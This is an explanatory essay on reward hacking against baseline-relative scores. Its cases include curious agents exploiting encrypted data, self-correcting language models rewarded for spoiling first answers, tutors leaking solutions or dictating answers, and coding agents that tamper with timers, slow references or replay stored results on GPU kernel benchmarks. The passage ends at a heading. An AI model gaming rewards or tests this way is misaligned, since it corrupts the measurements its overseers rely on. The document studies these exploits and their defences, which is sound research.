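Even a learner that never forgets can earn unlimited compression progress. Adding up Schmidhuber's rewards over the agent's life shows how. Most terms cancel, but each observation enters the test data between one reward and the next and leaves something behind. Apart from the size of the model itself, the total is

(bits each observation needed when it arrived) − (bits the final model needs for the whole history).

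The first part is the baseline, which is large when data initially look random. The agent therefore earns the most reward from data that are hard to compress at first but turn out to be simple. For example, a mass of puzzling measurements becomes simple once a physicist finds the law behind them. Schmidhuber argues that the same drive explains much of science, art and humour.

In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, recounts a 2009 conference where Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the best goal for an AI. Yudkowsky objected from the audience that this goal would favour building a device that encrypts very regular data and later reveals the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a secret 128-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it until the device reveals the key, and then little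 more than 128. The agent earns almost a million bits of progress, and the device can start again with a new key.

The measurement in this example is accurate, since both models are evaluated on the same data and the new one does compress it better. But the agent arranged for the old model to do badly, so the improvement doesn't measure how much the agent has learned about the world outside the device.

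Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* discusses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. Rayhawk's agent runs a program that turns a short random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The agent generates 2^n bits of output from an n-bit seed and looks up the seed only afterwards, so each additional bit in the seed doubles the reward.

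The objection depends on how the agent measures compression, as Looks shows. If only a program's length counts, not its running time, the agent can compress the sequence before it sees the seed, using a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence. Learning the seed then adds nothing. If the logarithm of the running time also counts, as in one of the measures Schmidhuber recommends, trying all 2^128 possible 128-bit keys adds about 128 to the measured size. Storing the key itself would add roughly the same amount, so the gain from seeing it is still tiny.

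Neither measure helps an agent that has to work on a real computer. It cannot try 2^128 keys, so until it sees the key, its best available model treats the sequence as random. Looks accepts that the objection holds for such agents, which are the ones compression progress was meant for. Looks suggests weighting data by importance, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence is worth nothing and compressing knowledge from books or images of faces is worth something. That would work if the weights were right, but the designer would then have to decide what is worth learning instead of relying on the principle to determine it.

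Schmidhuber does not appear to have published a direct reply, although Looks thanks him for discussing the matter. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) instead study whether an agent can use past progress to predict where it will make more. They prove that expected progress depends exponentially on how recently the last breakthrough came, and their experiments on three kinds of simple computer support this. The result may help an agent abandon dead ends, but it does not defend against the encryption device, because an agent that looked for more progress wherever it had last made some would presumably keep returning to the device as long as it kept receiving keys.

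### Fixed tests and unrewarded progress

Both exploits work only if the agent can influence the test data. A designer can instead choose a mixture of test tasks before training starts, keep it away from the agent, and reward the signed reduction in the model's loss on the whole mixture. The rewards then add up to the first loss minus the last, apart from a small difference if later rewards are discounted. Alternating between A and B earns nothing over a full cycle, whatever fixed weights the two tasks have. Learning to decode a device full of encrypted zeros also earns nothing, unless it helps with the test tasks. Static in the mixture does no harm because its loss stays about the same.

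A fixed mixture of tests limits the agent's curiosity, because the agent is rewarded only for learning that shows up in those tests. Designers turn to curiosity largely because they can't list in advance what the agent should discover. They could add the agent's discoveries to the mixture as it makes them, but that would also let in the encrypted data. A fixed mixture therefore suits a robot that has to master a known set of skills better than it suits an agent exploring an unknown world.

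A fixed mixture that is too narrow to serve as the reward can still serve as a check. Kim and colleagues evaluated their world models on test cases they had prepared for each kind of behaviour, separately from the reward that guided the agents. If an agent keeps receiving reward for learning progress while its loss on such a test stays flat, it is probably relearning old material or learning things that don't help on the test.

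The remaining option is to use learning progress to choose what the agent practises, without rewarding the policy for it. In the Minecraft system, the policy was rewarded for obtaining items, so it received less reward when it lost a skill and no bonus for relearning it. This removes the policy's direct incentive to lower the baseline, but the progress measure can still be flawed, because the version that counted only gains still produced cycles of forgetting. The program that chooses tasks has to track losses as well as gains, as absolute learning progress does.

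Rewards outside the progress measure can also bring back the incentive to lose skills. Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the policy a bonus for obtaining items that it could not yet obtain reliably, and withdrew the bonus once it could. An agent could regain the bonus by becoming unreliable again, but it would first have to fail over many games. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to find this strategy, and the reported results show no sign that it did. The incentive can also return through the program that chooses the tasks. If a designer replaces that program's fixed rule with a learner rewarded for total absolute progress, the learner does best by choosing tasks that make the agent forget.

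## Language models rewarded for correcting an answer or teaching a student

A language model rewarded for improving on its own answer can lower its baseline by getting the first answer wrong. This is quicker than a curious agent's method of forgetting, which takes a long stretch of training.

Researchers reward language models for correcting their answers because the models have often been poor at fixing their own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. After each answer, they told the model that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution, without revealing whether the answer was wrong. Accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of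 the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach a language model to correct itself. When they rewarded the model for a correct second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, it could earn just as much reward by answering well the first time and then repeating itself.

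### A bonus for the difference

Their method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two attempts, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the first stage only r₂ earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the untrained model would have written. The model can then raise its reward only by writing better second attempts, which breaks the habit of repeating itself. In the second stage both attempts earn their scores, and the second attempt also earns a bonus of

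α(r₂ − r₁).

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so correcting a wrong answer earns an extra 10 and spoiling a right one costs 10.

Suppose training credits the first attempt with everything that follows from it. Its return is then

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

When α is greater than 1, the coefficient of r₁ is negative, so a right first answer lowers the total. With α at 10, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. Even a model that would certainly keep a right first answer earns more on average by starting with a wrong one if its chance of correcting the mistake exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

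### Which attempt gets the credit

Whether training pushes a model towards this exploit depends on which rewards count towards each attempt. Kumar and colleagues counted only the reward given at that attempt, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. Training on the first attempt therefore used r₁ alone. The bonus counted only towards the second attempt, when the model could no longer change r₁. Each attempt, taken separately, therefore meets the independence condition.

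Under this way of assigning credit, the second attempt's reward is (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. Nothing the model writes in the second attempt affects r₁, so on average that term doesn't influence what the model learns from the attempt. Although the bonus looks like a reward for improvement, in effect it raises the weight on a right second answer from 1 to 11.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α at 1, which gives the first attempt credit for later rewards. The model again stopped correcting itself. That experiment is weak evidence about the exploit, because the first attempt's return was 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂, which still favours a right first answer. With that discount factor, spoiling the first answer raises the return only if α exceeds 1.25.

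Correct credit assignment removes the incentive, but the same weights produce both attempts, so training the second can still damage the first as a side effect. The accuracy figures show how much this mattered:

| Benchmark | First attempt, before and after training | Second attempt, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.6% → 60.0% | 41.4% → 64.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.7% → 52.4% | 56.7% → 64.6% |

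On HumanEval, the improvement between attempts rose by 9.2 points, from 3.0 to 12.2, and 1.3 of those points came from a worse first attempt. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that decline is two problems and may be chance. MATH is a better check because Kumar and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus. That version also scored 60.0% on first attempts, so the bonus does not seem to have lowered first-attempt accuracy.

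How much SCoRe helps depends heavily on the baseline. Its second attempts on MATH beat the untrained model's second attempts by 23.0 points, but the untrained model had changed many of its own right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe's second attempts beat the untrained model's first attempts by 11.8 points. A model that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer only once scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe, which used twice as many attempts. Kumar and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work on self-correction for using a weak prompt for the first response, which exaggerated the possible improvement.

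### A discount that leaves the incentive in place

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model rewarded only for the difference between two attempts may deliberately make the first one worse. The paper describes SCoRe's penalty on changing the first attempt as a defence against this. Kumar and colleagues say its purpose is instead to stop the two attempts from becoming copies of each other, and they apply the strong penalty in the first stage, before there is any bonus to exploit.

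The penalty also failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model that Cho and colleagues trained, and the reward collapsed to zero. They suspect that this model revises too little. Of its wrong second answers, 93% were barely changed from the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are nearly the same, a penalty on changing the first also restrains the second.

Their replacement gives both attempts a shared reward, γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁), in which r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that each program passes. They use γ = 0.5 and intend the extra r₁ term to protect the first answer. With that value, however, the reward simplifies to

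r₂ − 0.5r₁.

Two right answers earn 0.5, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. The training rule credits the whole amount to both attempts, so the model still has an incentive to get the first answer wrong, though a weaker one than if the reward were purely the difference between the two attempts' scores. This incentive disappears only when γ reaches 1.

Cho and colleagues nevertheless report that training improved initial responses, perhaps because the model tends to repeat itself. If both answers are the same, the reward is half their score, and the model can raise it only by improving both. A model that would otherwise keep a right first answer would have an incentive to spoil it only once it could correct the spoiled answer more than half the time.

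### Paying for a right first answer

Abbasloo and Cheng, whose method is called Self-Disagreement, also credit the whole return to both the first answer and the final one. They rely on the weights in the reward to discourage spoiling. After the model argues against its own first answer, it must rule on whether the challenge reached the right answer, and then commit to a final one. The reward is

β × (final answer right) + 0.4 × (ruling right) + 1 × (first answer right) − penalties,

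where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer, and 0.5 for ending on a wrong one after rejecting a right challenge. The multiplier β is normally 1. It rises to 2 when the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer without help.

A model that answers correctly and holds its position earns at most 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong and the challenge contains the right one, it earns at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the challenge is also wrong and the model corrects itself, it earns at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Deliberately getting the first answer wrong can therefore match honest answering but not beat it. It could earn more than honest answering if β were above 2 or the first answer had a smaller weight.

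| First answer → final answer | Difference bonus, α = 10, whole return credited to the first answer | SCoRe as Kumar and colleagues trained it, credit to the first answer | Cho and colleagues | Abbasloo and Cheng, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Wrong → right | 11 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Right → wrong | −9 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The tie rarely comes up in practice. When both the first answer and the challenge were wrong, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time. A model that knew the right answer but deliberately gave a wrong one would presumably recover more often than a model that didn't know it. The reward also removes the easiest way to fail on purpose, because a first answer that the grading program can't read replaces the entire reward with −0.75.

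Abbasloo and Cheng do not say which reward produced the exploit in their code base or how far first-answer accuracy fell, so their report shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

One of Abbasloo and Cheng's published comparisons happens to test a reward under which a model should score higher by spoiling its first answer. It halves the weight on the first answer, keeps β at 2 and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself. A right answer kept to the end scores at most 1.9, while a spoiled answer that the model corrects by itself scores up to 2.7. After 150 training steps, first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, against 71.0% with the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. Each version was trained only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model will not necessarily find the exploit in a short run even when it would raise the reward.

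### What the first-answer checks can establish

The main check is first-answer accuracy, averaged across nine benchmarks, for two small open models. After Self-Disagreement training, it rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B.

A rising average doesn't rule out spoiling, because training could teach a model to solve many new problems while it spoils a few it already knew. A better comparison is with a model trained on the same questions to answer only once, since spoiling would earn it no reward. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained such a model, and its averages were 54.1% and 37.0%. Much hidden spoiling is therefore unlikely in the runs they report.

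Their strongest evidence comes from a test in which they gave every model the same first answer, written by the untrained model, and the same challenge, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Self-Disagreement version of Qwen settled on the right answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the untrained version. For Gemma, the figures were 64.3% and 52.9%. The trained models could not have lowered the baseline in this test, so the gain must come from what they did after the challenge.

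Abbasloo and Cheng also trained SCoRe on their own data, with α at 10. On Qwen its first answers averaged 55.3%, close to the best. On Gemma they averaged 32.9%, while every other trained model scored between 36.9% and 37.1%. A bonus that held the first answers down would produce this pattern, but so would several other things:

- SCoRe does not reward the first attempt in its first stage, so Gemma's first answers had only 50 of the 100 training steps in which to improve.
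- About 5% of the first attempts in SCoRe's training runs on Gemma were unreadable, compared with under 2% for every other method, and an unreadable answer scores zero.
- The three training runs differed widely. On SAT mathematics questions the standard deviation between them was 10.8 points, and no other method's exceeded 1.4.

SCoRe's first answers on Gemma were also still better than the untrained model's 27.0%, so they did improve, but less than the others. Abbasloo and Cheng write that rewards were per turn, with no discounting across turns. This could mean that each attempt received only its own reward, as in the original method, or that the first attempt received the undiscounted sum, in which case the model would have had the full incentive to spoil its first answer. A run with the same two stages and α set to zero would show how much of the gap the bonus caused.

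### Tutors rewarded for a student's gain

When a model earns its reward by teaching someone else, designers can measure the baseline before it has said anything. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, do this in EDUARDO, a method for training language models to tutor mathematics. The student is a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its weights never change, so it starts every lesson with the same ability. Training on one problem works as follows:

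1. Before any lesson, the student attempts a test problem 16 times without help. The share it gets right becomes the baseline.
2. The tutor and the student discuss a different problem that requires the same method, for up to 22 turns. The tutor sees neither the test problem nor the baseline.
3. The student attempts the test problem 16 more times. It can reread what it wrote during the lesson, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote.

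The tutor's reward is the normalised gain if the student improved and the plain difference if it got worse. In one pair of problems, the lesson covers the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test problem is to find the sum for 34,034. The student solved the test problem in 3 of its 16 unaided attempts. If it solved 8 of 16 after the lesson, the tutor would earn (0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.38.

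Macina and colleagues point out that the tutor "cannot lower its own baseline". It also can't gain by giving the student the answer to the lesson problem, because the test has a different answer and the student can't see the tutor's words while taking it. One might expect a tutor trained this way to stop giving solutions away.

Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters on this reward alone, and it gave away the solution in 61% of its dialogues. They then trained another tutor with two extra conditions, which they call gates. A separate language model reads each dialogue, and the tutor receives a fixed −0.2 if it said something false or gave away the solution. The tutor trained with the gates gave away the solution in 31% of its dialogues. The student's average gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the gates and 0.25 with them.

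The tutor already had a habit of giving the student solutions, and training didn't remove it because the reward neither favored nor penalized it. The student learned about as much from copying a solution into its notes as from working one out. A sound baseline ensures that the reward measures the student's improvement, but designers still have to decide whether they care how the tutor achieves it.

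During development, Macina and colleagues also saw tutors get around the hidden text by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the part of the dialogue that the student could still read. The final rules therefore fail a tutor that dictates text for the student to repeat. The ablation experiments used only the smallest model and one training run per version, so the exact percentages could change, although the gap between 61% and 31% is large for a test of 494 problems.

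### A secure baseline can still be too low

The tutor cannot control EDUARDO's baseline, but that baseline comes from an unprepared student. In the later test, the student can consult its notes from working on a similar problem, and some of its improvement comes from that practice. Macina and colleagues also saw tutors exploit this by filling turns with nothing useful and receiving credit for the gain the student made unaided.

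Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts. Two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of their dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent tutors. A fairer baseline would come from a student that had worked through the lesson problem alone. The choice of test problems may also raise the measured gain slightly, because the researchers discarded problems that the student solved in more than 75% of the same 16 attempts that set the baseline. This favours problems on which the student happened to do worse than usual in those attempts.

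Neither fault affects comparisons between tutors much, because all of them face the same baseline. Comparing a tutor before and after training raises a separate problem. When Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor, the student's gain rose from 0.10 to 0.25. But before training, that model often used up its token allowance on private reasoning, and 70% of its messages reached the student empty, so Macina and colleagues mark its results as unreliable. Their largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, sent almost no empty messages before training, and its student's gain rose only from 0.22 to 0.29.

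### Earlier rewards for teachers

TutorRL, a 2025 method on which EDUARDO builds, rewards a tutor when the student solves the problem they have just discussed. The student can still see the whole dialogue during this test, so the tutor can earn the reward most quickly by stating the answer. The designers therefore added a penalty for giving the answer away and had to balance it against the reward. When Macina and colleagues tested the released TutorRL model, it gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. Subtracting an earlier score would not have helped, because the weakness is in the final test rather than the baseline.

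In other work, the student's weights change during the lesson. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) trains a teacher that controls how another program learns. In some experiments the teacher chooses where in a maze the student starts practising, and in others it sets how large a step the student takes at each update. The teacher loses 1 point per step until the student reaches a target performance. It also earns the signed change in the student's performance, which is again a reward for learning progress, but for the student's progress rather than the teacher's own.

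A teacher of this kind could make its student forget something and then teach it again. It would gain nothing, because the signed reward penalises the drop in performance as much as it rewards the recovery, and the extra steps lose points. The teacher also cannot lower the starting performance, because each teaching episode begins with a newly initialised student. Lewandowski and colleagues identify the reward as potential-based shaping and conclude that it does not change the best teaching policy.

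The shaping theorem also strictly requires the potential to be zero at the end of the task, but here the final performance stays in the sum. When performance is a classifier's accuracy, this matters little for comparing teachers whose students reach the target, because overshooting the target adds less than 1 point and every extra step subtracts a full point.

The progress reward helped in practice. In a simulated robot-arm task, the area under the student's learning curve averaged 34.6 when its teacher had trained with the progress reward and 16.5 when it had trained with the time penalty alone. In a task of navigating four connected rooms, the averages were 26.5 and 20.3.

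Lewandowski and colleagues also describe a variant for students whose scores have no fixed scale, in which the teacher earns +1 for any rise in performance and −1 for any fall. They note that this is no longer a potential function. On its own, it would reward a teacher for causing one large fall and then several small recoveries. If a student drops from 0.6 to 0.4 in one step and climbs back in two, the teacher earns a net +1 for no progress. The time penalty of 1 point per step prevents this, because a rise then earns 0 and a fall earns −2. But it also means that the reward no longer favours fast improvement over slow, as long as performance keeps rising.

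*WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) uses a small language model to write instructions for a larger one. The small model's reward is the larger model's average score with the instructions, minus its average over 10 attempts without them. The small model has no influence on those 10 attempts, so the baseline is as secure as EDUARDO's. A negative reward means that the instructions lowered the larger model's score. Ge and colleagues found that this can happen even when a strong model writes the instructions.

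However, subtracting the baseline in WST probably makes no difference to training, because the algorithm compares sets of instructions for the same problem, which all have the same baseline. EDUARDO's algorithm also compares attempts at the same problem, but the baseline matters there because the reward for failing a gate is always −0.2, while the other rewards depend on where the student started.

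## Speedup scores for AI-written programs

Developers also train and test language models on making existing programs run faster. The usual score is

speedup = reference program's time / new program's time.

The reference time is the baseline, and doubling it doubles the score, just as halving the new program's time would.

A slow reference doesn't always distort training. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with the speedup as its reward. As in WST, the method compares attempts at the same problem, which share a baseline. It divides the rewards by their spread, so a reference that takes twice as long as it should doesn't change the comparison, although it doubles the published speedup. But if the model slows the reference during one attempt, or makes one of its programs appear faster, that attempt beats the others and training reinforces the trick.

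### KernelBench and its reference

Much of this research concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). KernelBench, a widely used benchmark from 2025, has 250 problems: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each comes with a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model must write a faster program that produces the same outputs, within a tolerance. The main score, fastₚ, is the share of problems on which the new program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference.

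The standard reference runs in PyTorch's eager mode, which executes operations one at a time. PyTorch can also compile a program first, which merges operations and reduces memory access. Eager mode can still be fast, since its matrix multiplications and convolutions call highly tuned libraries, as *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) points out. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), a model attempted the 100 single operations and wrote correct programs for 51% of them, with a median speedup over eager mode of 1.0001.

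Li and colleagues timed their model's finished programs against several references. One reference used CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with little overhead.

| Reference | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Programs more than 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| Compiled, default settings | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| CUDA Graph | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |

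Compiling the reference lowered the mean speedup but raised the median, so the compiled version must have been slower than eager mode on some problems. These were mostly single operations. On complete networks, where there are more operations to merge, the mean speedup fell from 2.96 to 1.98.

Individual kernels can differ much more. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) reports a normalisation kernel that ran 12.52 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only 0.18 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. For a kernel that calculates a training loss, the figures were 0.91 and 24.87. Neither version of PyTorch was faster on both problems. Measured against the faster version for each problem, the kernels would score 0.18 and 0.91, and neither would count as an improvement.

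### Slow references, disturbed references and false times

A speedup can be too high because the benchmark's author chose a slow reference, because the submitted program interfered with the reference run, or because the time recorded for the submitted program is too short.

In Chen's example of a slow reference, one kernel was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search for improvements started. Some benchmarks use slow starting programs on purpose. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents correct but inefficient software, and the seven agents tested had average speedups between 3.1 and 9.9. This is a reasonable way to compare agents on the same tasks, but the speedups depend on how much inefficiency the benchmark's designers added.

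Documented cases of a submission slowing the reference are rare. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to cheat on KernelBench. One agent that could read the scoring code made the reference do unnecessary work, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents with that access succeeded in this way twice, but none of the 49 attempts without it did. The exploit lists published by Li and colleagues, NVIDIA and KernelBench's maintainers contain no other example.

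Such cases may seem rare partly because of what evaluators check. If a submission slows the reference, the submission's own time is still genuine, so checking that time reveals nothing wrong. Comparing the reference's time with its earlier times would be more useful. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) ran each unchanged reference 13 or 14 times, and the results typically varied by 0.9%, and by 3.0% at most, so a reference that suddenly took twice as long would be obvious.

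False times for the new program are much better documented. In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 programs exploited a loophole that made the timer miss part of their work. The overall speedup appeared to be 18, although the programs' real performance had not changed. Li and colleagues had to change the timing code because instructions in the prompt were not enough. The mean of 3.12 comes from the later version.

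*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU problems, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for cheating. About 300 tampered with the timer, hid work from it or replayed stored results. Another 259 calculated with less precision than the problem required, so their times were real but for easier work. Automatic checks and a language model made these judgements, so the exact rate depends on how accurate they were.

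Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) report the largest correction, in *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 kernels. They deliberately weakened their test by using the same inputs every time. One program stored its answer and returned it when it recognised the inputs, which gave a speedup of 5,309, but on fresh inputs it was 20 times as fast as the reference. With the protections in place, automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection. That rate is not comparable with NVIDIA's 14.5%, because the models and checks were different and a program that relies on stored answers can simply be marked incorrect.

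### Running the reference separately

A weak baseline is easy to confuse with a flaw in the evaluation code. Chen cites an AI system from Sakana AI as a public example of a weak baseline. The system's claimed speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after a clean-up. But by Chen's own account, the system had exploited a hole in the evaluation code, which a faster baseline would not have closed.

A fairly direct way to keep a submission from disturbing the reference is to run the two in separate processes, so that neither can change the other's memory. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) does this for the eager, compiled and new versions of each program. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) also keeps the timing and accuracy checks in processes that the new kernel can't reach, which protects the timer. A program in its own process can still return a stored answer or calculate with less precision.

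The original and new programs should run on the same machine, even if they run in separate processes. Chen found that the same settings gave a speedup of 1.174 on one computer and 1.0049 on another of the same model, even though each had its own baseline measurement. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs the two programs alternately in the same protected environment, so a change in the machine's speed affects both. Lin and colleagues lock the GPU's clock speed and prepare the reference timings separately, so a submission has no reference run to disturb.

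Isolation can also block legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues used AI agents to write defences for KernelBench, including process isolation, then tested them on one problem using 133 attacks based on published exploits. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 62% to zero, but the final defences also rejected every legitimate solution. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, including a form of process isolation, 98% of legitimate solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

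### Fresh and hidden inputs

Testing a program on fresh inputs stops it from reusing stored answers. Budanaz and colleagues generate one secret set of inputs for practice scores and another for the final grade. One agent tried to work out the hidden inputs from its practice scores, but gained nothing because the final inputs were different.

Testing a program on new random numbers doesn't prevent gaming if the numbers all share a property that lets the program skip the work. In Chen's tests, two programs were supposed to apply functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and alter negative ones. All the inputs were positive, so the programs could return them unchanged, and they recorded speedups of 61,000x. A rule that sets aside any speedup above 10x for human review caught both.

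Whether agents can see how the inputs are generated also matters. For one problem in HPCAgent-Bench, the generator that agents could read always placed the item to be found in the same part of the data. Twelve final answers searched that part first, though the task didn't justify doing so. These answers failed because the graders' hidden generator sometimes placed the item earlier. Hiding the inputs or their generator doesn't correct for a slow reference, which can be just as slow on new inputs.

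### Stronger references

Replacing eager mode with a compiled reference usually leaves less room for improvement. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) found that all the models it tested generally scored lower against the compiled reference, and that trivial changes that slightly beat eager mode typically no longer counted as wins. Poddar and colleagues report average speedups over compiled PyTorch of 1.40 on KernelBench's single operations, 1.15 on its sequences and 1.07 on its complete networks. *KernelFoundry* (2026) compared five kernels with oneDNN, a library often hand-written in assembly language. Three were faster than oneDNN, and the speedups across all five ranged from 0.35 to 1.79.

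More tuning does not always make the reference program faster. *KernelBand* (2025) reports that the same kernels averaged a speedup of 1.87x over PyTorch compiled with default settings, but 2.16x over PyTorch compiled with its most extensive tuning. It suggests that the tuning was too specialised to particular input sizes.

Accelerate Bench, published in November 2026, tested how much a better-configured reference matters for complete programs. It gives coding agents 32 scientific applications to speed up. Its score is the share of running time saved, so a twofold speedup earns 50% and a hundredfold speedup earns 99%. The 16 agents scored between 25.5% and 67.4%.

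Liu and colleagues then built a second set of references without changing any source code. They followed a recipe, fixed in advance, that turned on stronger compiler optimisation, enabled the processor's faster instructions and used the permitted number of parallel threads. They kept a change only if it helped. Against these references, each agent's score fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points, and the ranking barely changed.

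Liu and colleagues break down the drop only for GPT-6 Astra, and most of it came from GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. The default build of GROMACS left the processor's vector instructions switched off, and changing the settings made it 2.23 times as fast. In its three runs, GPT-6 Astra had made GROMACS between 2.18 and 2.21 times as fast, which saves about 55% of the original time but nothing compared with the better-configured version. Each task is a thirty-second of the score, so GROMACS accounted for 1.7 points of the agent's 2.1-point drop.

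The check makes it unlikely that most of the agents' gains came from settings neglected in the original benchmark. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the original code, because the second reference was the original program on 23 of the 32 tasks, and no reference contained improved code. GPT-6 Astra made a task that solves systems of equations run 29 to 37 times as fast, and Liu and colleagues note that the equations allow a more direct method. An expert's reference might use that method too, which would make the speedup much smaller.

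Expert-written references can also be unreliable. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) re-ran programmers' improvements from several benchmarks on other machines. Only 39 tasks from the benchmark GSO and 11 from SWE-Perf still met those benchmarks' original rules. Budanaz and colleagues put the total number of tasks at 102 for GSO and 140 for SWE-Perf. Many of the SWE-Perf improvements were so small that ordinary timing variation could hide them.

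### Physical limits as anchors

A processor can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so every task has a minimum run time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates this minimum for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an H100 GPU. The task takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum is the longer of the two times, and any recorded time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. A false time of 0.2 milliseconds would still pass this check, even if the program really took 1 millisecond.

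Lin and colleagues use such limits in the score itself, partly because speedup is a poor guide to how much improvement remains. In their data, a program's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from the hardware limit (0.10). A program could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit allows. Their SOL score, named after the "speed of light", is

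(baseline − limit) / [(new − limit) + (baseline − limit)],

where each term is a time. A program that matches the scoring baseline gets 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit gets 1.0.

The score still contains a baseline, so a slow one still raises it. Take a program that runs in 6 milliseconds when the limit is 4:

| Baseline time | Speedup | SOL score | Limit / new time |
|---|---|---|---|
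| 10 ms | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20 ms | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Doubling the baseline time doubles the speedup but raises the SOL score by less than a fifth. The effect on the SOL score shrinks as a program approaches the limit and disappears at the limit, as with normalised gain.

NVIDIA's own results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Programs written by its optimising agents had a median SOL score of 0.732 when the baseline was the PyTorch reference. Lin and colleagues then made the successful programs the new scoring baseline, so those programs now score 0.5 by definition. They keep this baseline unpublished and may replace it as stronger programs appear. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but outsiders can't check whether the baseline is slow, and a score means little unless readers know which release it came from.

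The last column of the table avoids the problem by using a level score, the limit divided by the new program's time. Lin and colleagues write that NVIDIA's internal kernel teams already measure performance as a percentage of the hardware limit. The score depends on calculating the limit correctly. NVIDIA's calculation uses the size of the data but not its contents, so a program that legitimately exploits repeated values could beat the calculated limit. Lin and colleagues therefore treat such a result as a reason to review both the program and the calculation. A falsely short time raises the score even if it is still longer than the limit, so the timer still needs protection.

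## Before-and-after comparisons of fine-tuned models

The usual baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning. Researchers can lower its score without changing the model by testing it with a prompt it handles poorly or on questions it has already got wrong. Poor prompts have mostly inflated claims about ability, while claims about safety more often rely on questions chosen because the original model had failed them.

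### Starting scores in four reasoning papers

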